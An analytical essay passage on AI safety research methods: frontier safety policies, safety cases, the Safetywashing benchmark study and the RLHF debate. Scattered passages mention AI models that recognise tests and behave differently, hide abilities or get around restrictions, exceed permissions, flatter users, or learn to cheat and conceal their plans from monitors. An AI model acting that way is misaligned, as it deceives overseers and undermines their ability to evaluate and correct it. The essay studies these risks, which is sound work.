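Other industries mostly apply these methods to machines they already have, but Hendrycks and Mazeika also want to influence machines that nobody has built yet. They compare this to saving for retirement, which people do without knowing what their old age will be like. They suggest making the problems clearer through good datasets and benchmarks, building in safety early, making safety cheaper and attacks more expensive, and having ideas ready for a crisis. They advise researchers choosing between problems to consider how much risk a solution would remove, how few people are working on it, and how much progress extra effort would bring.

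Their main example of building in safety early is the internet. Many of its first protocols had no security features, which has caused problems ever since. They also cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development.

The estimate of how many safety decisions are made early in development comes from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, a report that F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense in 1984. Hendrycks and Mazeika say it combines findings from several technologies, but they give no such estimate for AI, which may well be different. Aircraft designers settle the shape of a wing on paper, and changing it later means building another wing. AI developers also make early choices that are hard to undo, such as what data to train on, but they can train a finished model further or add filters, permissions and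 monitoring. The number of early decisions also doesn't show how much each one matters.

"Early" also means something different in the report than in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper. In an aircraft programme, it refers to the first stages of one design, when the people deciding already know roughly what they are building. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the figure to support research done years in advance, perhaps by people who will never work for the company that builds the system. The report's 75% doesn't measure how much of that research will reach the designers.

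The more modest claim, that adding safety late is expensive, has better support. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. Many tasks stayed paused until the company could move them to upgraded systems. Nobody knows what the same protections would have cost a few years earlier, and some of them address abilities that earlier models didn't have.

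The advice to make safety measures use fewer resources depends less on predicting the future. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. A researcher who halved that figure would make it easier for any company to leave the monitor on, whatever its next model looks like. The advice to make attacks harder works in a similar way, because defenders don't need perfect security if an attack would take more resources than it is worth.

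Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to develop safety methods before anyone wants them. They quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Safety engineering has spread among AI companies since 2022, which gives some chance to see whether this advice works.

### Capability thresholds and the pressure to drop them

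Companies have most visibly adopted the language of risk management in their frontier safety policies, which describe how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023 and the first company tried it that September. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, twelve had published one.

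Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company must have stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and the company must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it then needs safeguards even during development. Thresholds like these let a company act on test results before anyone has been hurt.

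*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close some of the gap by adopting what their competitors have already promised. The scores measure what the policies promise, and the companies may do more or less than that.

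The weakest part of the AI companies' policies is the calculation behind their thresholds. In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers trace the ways an initial fault could lead to a release of radiation and estimate the probability of each step. An AI company that followed this method would state the highest probability it would accept for a given harm, then show that its safeguards keep the risk below that level. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most companies also scored near zero on plans to look for unidentified risks. Whether or not his numbers are right, Carlsmith's method of assigning a probability to each of six premises is closer to probabilistic risk assessment than most of these policies are.

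Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken all their standards at once, since each company can cite the others to justify its own. Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed this kind of competitive pressure as a systemic factor.

The clearest case so far came from Anthropic, the company with the highest score. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight policies, including Anthropic's. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the new policy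 no longer requires a pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

Competition doesn't always prevent a pause. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's position that it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public. However, OpenAI acted after a break-in had happened, which is later than Anthropic's old pledge was meant to apply.

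OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt its competitive position and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI proposed common standards that would require companies to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a threshold.

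The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It bases them largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Because companies measure perplexity in different ways, each has room to claim that it hasn't crossed a limit.

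### Safety cases

A company can use a threshold to decide when to worry about a system, but not to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Other industries judge this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must explain why the system is safe and provide evidence, not just show that testers found no danger.

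*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain in a safety case why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments: that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if it had the ability, and that the model is unlikely to try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer use it once their models gain the ability.

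In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes an attempt to write a safety case for a real system, after more than two years of work on the subject. His team made a few dozen small claims about the model and its monitoring. It then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine ways the model might cause harm, arguing that each risk was low. If each argument has an independent 99% chance of being right, there is only a 91% chance that all nine are. Reaching 99% overall would require about 99.9% confidence in each argument, which a couple of pages of prose can rarely justify.

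OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

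The guidelines are more specific about procedure. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports these requirements:

- The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
- A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply.
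- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- The company holds the leader responsible for a run accountable for its safety case in performance reviews.

Several of these rules address the organisation more than the model, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended. The dissenting report and the vetoes separate duties, and the performance reviews change what the company rewards. The guidelines seem to depart from their advice on one point, because they call for a root-cause analysis after serious misbehaviour. Researchers would rerun parts of the training, or leave something out, to see what caused the behaviour. This is a good way to find out whether a particular training task taught a model to cheat, but it can't explain why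 reviewers let the task through or why the model could reach the internet. The warning against stopping at one cause still applies to those questions.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

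The people with a veto still work for OpenAI, which loses money when a release is delayed. That month the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, to examine its models and safeguards alongside its own safety cases. Apollo Research, one of the four, will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether such behaviour would be visible in their reasoning. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they had less access than the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

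This sequence fits the advice about crises fairly well. The proposal for safety cases had been in print for about two years when OpenAI adopted it as a goal, some ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It is much harder to credit *X-Risk Analysis* itself. METR traces the company policies to its own 2023 proposal, and the law has since given companies another reason to write them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California and European Union rules. Anyone who wanted to borrow from aviation or nuclear power could also go straight to those industries, as Stelling and colleagues largely did.

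### Too few accidents to learn from

The most serious objection to borrowing these methods is that other industries learned from accidents over decades, and AI developers may not be able to. An engineer can estimate how often a valve fails from the records of thousands of similar valves. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons why AI is different. Some of the harm could be global or irreversible, leaving no second attempt. Abilities may improve faster than safeguards. An AI system might also hide what it can do or get around its restrictions.

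AI now produces smaller failures that companies can learn from, much as airlines learn from near misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal trials in new ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that models which did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

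This kind of record has limits. A valve made this year is much like one made last year, but a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so old failures may be a poor guide to new ones. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave accordingly, which is why OpenAI tells developers in its guidelines to track this. A hundred cases of agents exceeding their permissions would show how often agents do that, but not how likely one is ever to take permanent control.

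The objection applies most to methods that need a failure rate, such as probabilistic risk assessment and any attempt to express humanity's chance of survival as a number of nines, as in 99.9%. It matters less for the design principles, since a company can decide to keep an agent off the internet without knowing how often it would try to break into someone else's systems.

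## The request to improve safety without improving general capabilities

Keeping an agent off the internet makes it less dangerous without making it more capable, but much of what researchers call safety work does make models more capable. Training a model to give fewer false answers, for example, often also increases its general knowledge. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this overlap has caused a lot of confusion about which research reduces existential risk. They ask researchers to show that a method improves safety more than a general improvement in the model would.

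In this request, "general capabilities" means abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning about typical problems, and making a series of decisions in typical environments. The definition is limited to typical cases because no method can do well on every mathematically definable task.

Greater capability can help or harm safety. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause an accident through ignorance, and one that plans further ahead may avoid actions it can't undo. But such models are more useful to terrorists, and more dangerous if they have bad goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, in which someone can be knowledgeable, curious and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

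If a new model does better on a safety test and is also more capable, we can't tell from the score whether we are safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research.

Capabilities research also has side effects on safety. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general data, makes models more accurate, but also more robust and better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Safety goals can also involve capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness, for example, into accuracy (being right), calibration (being confident only as often as one is right) and honesty (asserting only what one holds to be true). Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

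### Three models and a two-step test

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the request with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B has a better safety score than model A and the same general capabilities. Model C also has a better safety score than model A, but it is more capable too. Even if models B and C improve the safety score equally, model B is the clearer gain, because model C's extra capability could help or harm.

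"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" recommends that researchers measure how much a method improves a safety score, then check whether it can also be used to raise general capabilities, such as accuracy at labelling photographs or points won in Atari games. The paper's x-risk sheet includes questions about this balance between safety and capabilities.

The test can use either of two standards. The looser one requires a method to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. The stricter one, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend to anyone who wants to be more cautious, requires that the method hardly raise general capabilities. A method that improves safety a lot and capabilities somewhat would meet only the looser standard.

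Their worked example is anomaly detection, which both had already published on. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. A program trained on its categories will sometimes be given a picture that fits none of them, and a safe program should flag it. Researchers score this by the chance that the program rates a random odd picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

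Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted anomaly detection scores against accuracy for ordinary ImageNet models and found that more accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies. A researcher could therefore report progress on anomaly detection just by building a better classifier, which would move the result up along the trend line. Methods designed for detecting anomalies can raise the score above the line with little change in accuracy. A very good detector also requires such methods, because extending the line to 100% accuracy gives a detection score of only about 88%.

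Anomaly detection is a favourable example because ImageNet accuracy is a widely accepted measure of capability in vision, many ordinary models are available for comparison, and a researcher can often add a detector to a finished model without retraining it. Someone studying whether AI agents seek power has none of these advantages.

Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a "safety vs. capabilities" framing would be counterproductive, and that people will eventually need greater capabilities to reach their full potential. They want other researchers to pursue the benefits of AI while safety researchers reduce the risk of rare disasters, much as security engineers work alongside other software engineers. Under their proposal, however, safety researchers have to measure how a new method affects capabilities, but capabilities researchers don't have to measure how one affects safety.

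### Measuring distance from the line

Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they give no formula for it. Dividing one score by the other would be a poor choice, because test scores have no natural zero. Adding ten easy questions to a safety test would change every model's ratio without making any model safer. Their ImageNet plot suggests a more usable measure:

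Distance above the line = measured safety score − safety score that the line predicts at that level of capability

The line comes from ordinary models without the new method. Suppose their safety score is always ten points below their accuracy. All the numbers in this table are invented, and models D and E are additions to the original three.

| Model | Accuracy | Safety score | Score predicted by the line | Distance above the line |
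|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 60 | +8 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| D | 78 | 74 | 68 | +6 |
| E | 60 | 58 | 50 | +8 |

Model C gains ten points of safety over model A, more than model B does, but any ordinary model with 80% accuracy would have done as well. Model D has the best safety score and a better balance than model A, but it also has a large capabilities externality, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which of the two standards one uses.

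Model E is as far above the line as model B, yet it scores lower than model A on both accuracy and safety. If researchers report only the distance from the line, a method that merely damages a model can look like progress, though few companies would want to use it. Researchers should therefore report the raw safety and capability scores as well.

Real models also don't fall exactly on a line. If ordinary models typically fall five points above or below it, model B's eight points could be partly luck. A researcher who tries several measures of capability can pick the one that makes a method look best. Researchers could reduce these problems by choosing the measure in advance, showing how widely ordinary models scatter, and trying the method on several models.

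### How the balance can improve while risk rises

A better balance doesn't guarantee less risk. In another invented case, an old model scores 40 on both capability and safety, and its successor scores 60 on capability and 72 on safety. The ratio of safety to capability has risen from 1 to 1.2.

Now suppose the safety score is the percentage of attacks that the safeguards stop. The share of attacks that succeed has fallen from 60% to 28%. But if the damage from a successful attack doubles with every ten points of capability, the 20-point rise in capability means each success now does four times as much harm. Expected damage per attack has nearly doubled, from 0.6 units (0.60 × 1) to 1.12 (0.28 × 4). A model's distance above a line has the same weakness, because it compares the model with others of similar capability, and all of them may be too dangerous.

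Hendrycks and Mazeika say researchers should report safety scores together with capabilities externalities "so as to demonstrate a reduction in total risk". But reporting both is not enough to show this unless someone also estimates how much risk each extra unit of capability adds.

The balance is more useful for choosing what to study than for deciding whether to release a model. A single researcher has little influence on how fast the whole field advances, but can reasonably ask which project would make future models safer at a given level of capability. A company considering a release must consider the model's total risk. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, comparing it with the trend for similarly capable models would not have settled whether it was safe to sell.

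### Objections that the paper answers

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply to three objections, one of which is that researchers need more capable models to study some long-term safety problems. They answer that researchers can already study many neglected problems, that capabilities research is not neglected, and that safety researchers can use the stronger models the rest of the field builds.

Events since 2022 partly support both sides. Researchers could not have studied an attack like the one on Hugging Face with 2022 models, so some safety questions did need stronger models. But those models arrived without safety researchers having to build them. The advice to wait works less well for people outside the AI companies, who depend on them for access to the strongest models.

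Some research teams also object that they have better motives than their rivals and should therefore reach powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika strongly doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they say, spending the same resources on safety might reduce risk more. The close competition between companies in 2026 suggests they were right to doubt that a lead would last.

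The remaining objection is that safety work gives people a false sense of security, which leads them to deploy models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that this could become a problem, but note that many companies in 2022 had no safety research team, which was a more pressing concern.

### Does useful safety work always improve the product?

Some alignment researchers think the emphasis on externalities is a mistake. Companies hold back from using AI in many jobs because it is unreliable, so almost any real gain in reliability makes AI easier to sell. A search company, for instance, would pay a great deal for a model that doesn't confidently state falsehoods. If every such gain counted against a project, safety researchers would have to avoid the problems that today's models have, which are the ones where machine learning progresses fastest. They would give up realistic ways of making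 AI safe in return for small delays.

A defender of the 2022 argument can reply that safety work can make a model more commercially valuable without making it more generally capable, just as better locks make a car easier to sell without making it faster. Safer models may reach the market sooner, but a rule against every such indirect effect would also forbid discussing existential risk, because that also draws attention and money to AI.

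The reply works for some safety research, since methods that stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous advice seldom make the model better at reasoning. The reply works less well when the fault that makes a model unsafe also makes it perform poorly.

Much of the dispute depends on how much safety is needed to offset a given gain in capabilities, which nobody has measured. Suppose one project would produce ten units of safety and one unit of capability, while another would produce one unit of safety and no capability. If each unit of capability does as much harm as x units of safety do good, the first project has a net value of 10 − x and the second has a net value of 1, so the first is better when x is below 9. Under a rule against all externalities, researchers would choose the second project whatever the value of x.

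The strict rule is still defensible because researchers judge their own projects, and those at AI companies have careers and shares that depend on the companies' success. They will find it easy to believe that their work improves capabilities only slightly. Requiring them to keep capabilities nearly level leaves less room for wishful thinking, though it will sometimes rule out a good project.

### The doomed climber

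A different objection applies even to safety work that adds no capability. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety* describes a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and wants chalk for her hands. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so if she were given it, she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has the same form:

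1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They suggest counting an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues call this highly implausible and offer the argument as a puzzle, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. An optimist can deny that failure is certain. Someone who believes in mitigation can reply that people will limit the damage. A "holist", in their terms, also considers what happens after the first failure, such as what people might learn from it.

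They think all three replies face serious difficulties, and they raise three for the optimist. First, safety measures depend on fallible people to write the rules and the code. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. Third, if defenders use AI that is evenly matched with the AI that threatens them, a brief advantage for the threat could be enough for a disaster.

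But the argument holds only if failure is close to certain. In an invented example, a safety measure cuts the chance of a serious failure from 90% to 60% but makes any failure 20% worse. Expected damage still drops by a fifth, from 0.9 to 0.72. Cappelen and colleagues also concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument holds only until the climber reaches a height that might be fatal. For anyone concerned with extinction, an AI system able to kill everyone has already reached that height, and delaying its failure from then on gives people more years to live. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI might do worse things than kill us, such as enslaving and torturing people for eternity.

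The climber analogy fits better when a safety measure hides small failures. For instance, a developer who penalises a model for writing down its plans to cheat loses the warning those plans provide, and may go on to build something more powerful. That is a good reason to reject such a measure, but it doesn't count against a better off switch.

### How the Safetywashing study worked

In 2022 the evidence for the request was mainly the ImageNet plot. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on a much larger scale by measuring how closely popular safety benchmarks follow general capabilities. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, whether deliberately or not. Hendrycks and Mazeika were both on the team, and Hendrycks supplied the idea, so the study develops their argument more than it independently checks it. It was published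 in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track.

They worked with 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and ran a separate analysis on 27 base models, which hadn't had that training. The method had four steps:

1. They collected every model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering such things as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They rescaled each benchmark so that it had the same average and the same spread across models.
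3. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. The result for each model is its capability score.
4. They compared the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, always arranged so that a higher score meant safer.

In symbols, if z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then

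Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The score gives more weight to benchmarks that distinguish the models better. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the rest. Among the chat models whose scores the paper lists, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56.

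The last step compares the two rankings using a Spearman correlation, which is 100% if they are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. As examples of high correlations, they note that the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

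They also compared safety scores with the computing power used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the chat models. The correlations were mostly similar to those with general capabilities. A developer could therefore raise many of the safety scores by training a bigger model for longer.

### Which benchmarks followed capability

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. This selection shows how much the results varied among chat models.

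| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Copes with sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers in conversation that a model acting as judge rates highly | 78.7% |
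| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG attacks | Resists strings of text designed by computer to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
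| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY and GPQA are in the list because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods have really been ways to improve question answering. At the bottom of the table, more capable chat models flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The weapons result is unsurprising because the benchmark tests knowledge, which increases with capability.

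Benchmarks with the same apparent purpose could have opposite correlations with ordinary accuracy. The correlation was 97.9% for ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for programs to label, and −41.8% for robustness to small changes that an attacker calculates from the model itself. BBQ, a test of bias, includes some unambiguous questions mainly for comparison. Scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet companies such as Google DeepMind have cited them as evidence of safety.

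Calibration shows how this can happen. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Ren and colleagues point out that it has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of P × (1 − P)

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error term and P(1 − P), where P is how often the model is right when it states a given level of confidence. A lower score is better. Suppose one model always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another always claims 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their error terms are zero, but the first scores 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and the second about 0.05 (0.95 × 0.05). The Brier score therefore makes the more accurate model look better calibrated. Among chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1%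 for a measure of calibration error alone.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had warned in 2022 that work on users' preferences and on truthfulness would mostly make models more capable, and in these results the usual benchmarks for both did correlate closely with capability. They were right about calibration too, provided that researchers measure it properly. But they had also suggested teaching models lasting human values instead of users' preferences, and ETHICS, a benchmark whose development Hendrycks had led, correlated with capability more strongly than MT-Bench did. Ren and colleagues didn't test anomaly detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example, because they left out areas without well-established benchmarks.

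Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability and look for safety properties that don't simply improve with capability. They want companies to stop claiming a model is safer unless its safety has improved more than capability alone would explain. They blame safetywashing on public relations, researchers hoping to please grant-makers, and a habit of counting anything from a famous safety team as safety research. These explanations are plausible, but the study includes no data on them.

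Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from imagined future risks to research problems, is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research on safety. That conclusion is too broad for their evidence, because the correlations show only that people are bad at guessing which benchmark scores will correlate with capabilities. A theorist could guess badly and still be right about which dangers matter. The paper does accept that speculation can help people spot possible failures early.

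### Criticisms of the study

Members of the team summarised the results in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and readers raised several problems in the comments. The most important was that a safety score could rise with capability across a set of models even if capability did not improve it, because newer models tend to be more capable and have usually also had more safety training. If companies began removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the negative correlation for the weapons benchmark might turn positive without any change in the benchmark. Someone who wanted a new benchmark to show a low correlation with capability could also get that result by choosing which models to test.

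A member of the team agreed that the correlations don't show a causal link and depend on the choice of models, and thought the method made most sense for models built with the same techniques, or even from the same family. Limiting comparisons to such models would help with the problem of newer safety training but leave fewer models to compare.

Another reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences. If 26 models scored between 50 and 51 on a safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but no company could advertise a gain of less than one point. The team member largely accepted this and said they hadn't thought closely about whether the slope of the line would be better.

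The figures also go out of date. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, TruthfulQA scores tracked capability less closely among weaker models than they did by 2024, and sycophancy scores may also come to track it more closely. The study used models released by mid-2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the method is easy to repeat on newer ones.

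Another difficulty is that the study tests benchmarks, whereas the original request was about methods. Even a correlation of 78.7% leaves more than a third of the variation in ranking unexplained (1 − 0.787² ≈ 0.38), so a good method could still raise a model's safety score above what its capabilities predict. Hendrycks and Mazeika used anomaly detection on ImageNet to show that researchers could make separate progress on safety. Performance on that benchmark also followed accuracy, so a researcher who avoided every correlated benchmark would have passed it over.

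Ren and colleagues have a partial answer. Researchers can hold capability constant by testing a method on the same model before and after, but they say that norms like this have historically been weak. For example, early work on robustness to blurred or damaged pictures used scores that accounted for capability, and later work moved away from them. A benchmark on which greater capability can't raise the score doesn't depend on researchers following such a norm. This is a sensible reason to prefer such benchmarks when they exist, but it doesn't justify ignoring a dangerous fault because the only available test for it tracks capability.

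A high correlation can even be useful, because if a safety property reliably improves as models become more capable, safety researchers can leave it to others and work on problems that greater capability won't solve. The summary describes the ideal as finding training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. But the correlation has to be strong enough, and the improvement has to come early enough, to prevent harm. For example, a model may become steadily more truthful and still not be truthful enough for the job people give it.

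### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is hard to judge under any rule about capabilities externalities, because it began as safety research and then helped produce ChatGPT, a hugely popular product. In June 2022, more than five months before ChatGPT's release, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that training language models on human preferences was a source of these externalities. They argued that researchers often described the preferences as human values, but that many were preferences about tasks such as summarising text or writing code, and that users prefer smarter models.

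In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Christiano wrote that he still thought his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 had been justified, and that he found the arguments that it had done harm overall unpersuasive. But he didn't claim that all RLHF research was good. He wrote that alignment research should address real alignment problems, and that people should stop assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment.

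In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and a critic argued about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. The critic said RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3. He thought OpenAI could have got a very similar effect by training on examples of good conversations, and he had seen only modest differences between two OpenAI models trained with and without RLHF. He also expected that, without him, the ChatGPT team, which he believed John Schulman had led, would still have found RLHF or an equally good method.

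The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which the critic considered commercially unviable because it had behaved so badly in public. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, then RLHF had made the difference between a viable product and a failure. The evidence that Microsoft had trained it that way was an outsider's guess.

Christiano and the critic also disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. The critic estimated that it had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment, an increase of 2% to 5% on a 2023 total of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that increase, but guessed that without ChatGPT, AI able to do most of what people can do would have arrived only one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because this money would go more directly into building such AI than most investment does.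 The critic was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, which could make AI harder to regulate.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks of human preference mostly followed general capability, and that some of the best base models did better on MT-Bench than many chat models. This supports Christiano's view that the underlying model matters a great deal, but it also means that a company can't use these benchmarks alone as evidence of safety. Calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so chat training seems to have made models' confidence less reliable. Chat training includes more than RLHF, however, so the study doesn't show which part of it caused this.

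RLHF might well have passed the two-step test. If it raised scores on standard capability benchmarks only a little while making answers more acceptable to people, a researcher in 2022 could have reported a good balance. But both sides in the comments were arguing about customers, investors and rival companies, which benchmarks don't measure. Another commenter made the related point that a small difference in accuracy between two models may be a poor guide to which one will make money once people start trying to abuse it.

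Christiano conceded that most of the research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and began to work only later, which favours the advice to wait for stronger models. He had expected some of it to produce interesting results on much smaller models, and was wrong about the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have worked on other problems in the meantime. But he thought the best argument that his field had done harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models at all.

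## The request to report the risks of one's own research

Christiano assessed the effects of his RLHF research years after he had done it. In March 2018, Brent Hecht and eleven other computer scientists had proposed that researchers think about such effects before publishing. In a post for a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional society, they compared their colleagues to doctors who describe what a treatment cures and ignore its side effects, however serious.

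The proposed remedy relied on peer reviewers' existing power over publication. To get a paper accepted, an author would have to rigorously consider all its reasonable broader impacts, both good and bad.

Critch and Krueger quote this proposal at length in ARCHES and follow it by adding a short section called "Consideration of Side Effects" to every research direction. They included directions that could do harm, because leaving them out would have produced "a very empty document". They ask readers to treat the side effects as possible outcomes that people should avoid, and they call their method of assessing research highly rudimentary.

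Critch and Krueger had an easier task than the researchers Hecht had in mind. They were mostly describing whole areas of research, so they had little to lose by admitting that an area might backfire. Someone presenting their own new method has to get the paper past reviewers and may need it to support a job application. ARCHES also could not require anyone else to write such a section.

### From a statement to a checklist

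In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and its future consequences for society. The organisers announced the rule before ARCHES appeared, so ARCHES can't have prompted it.

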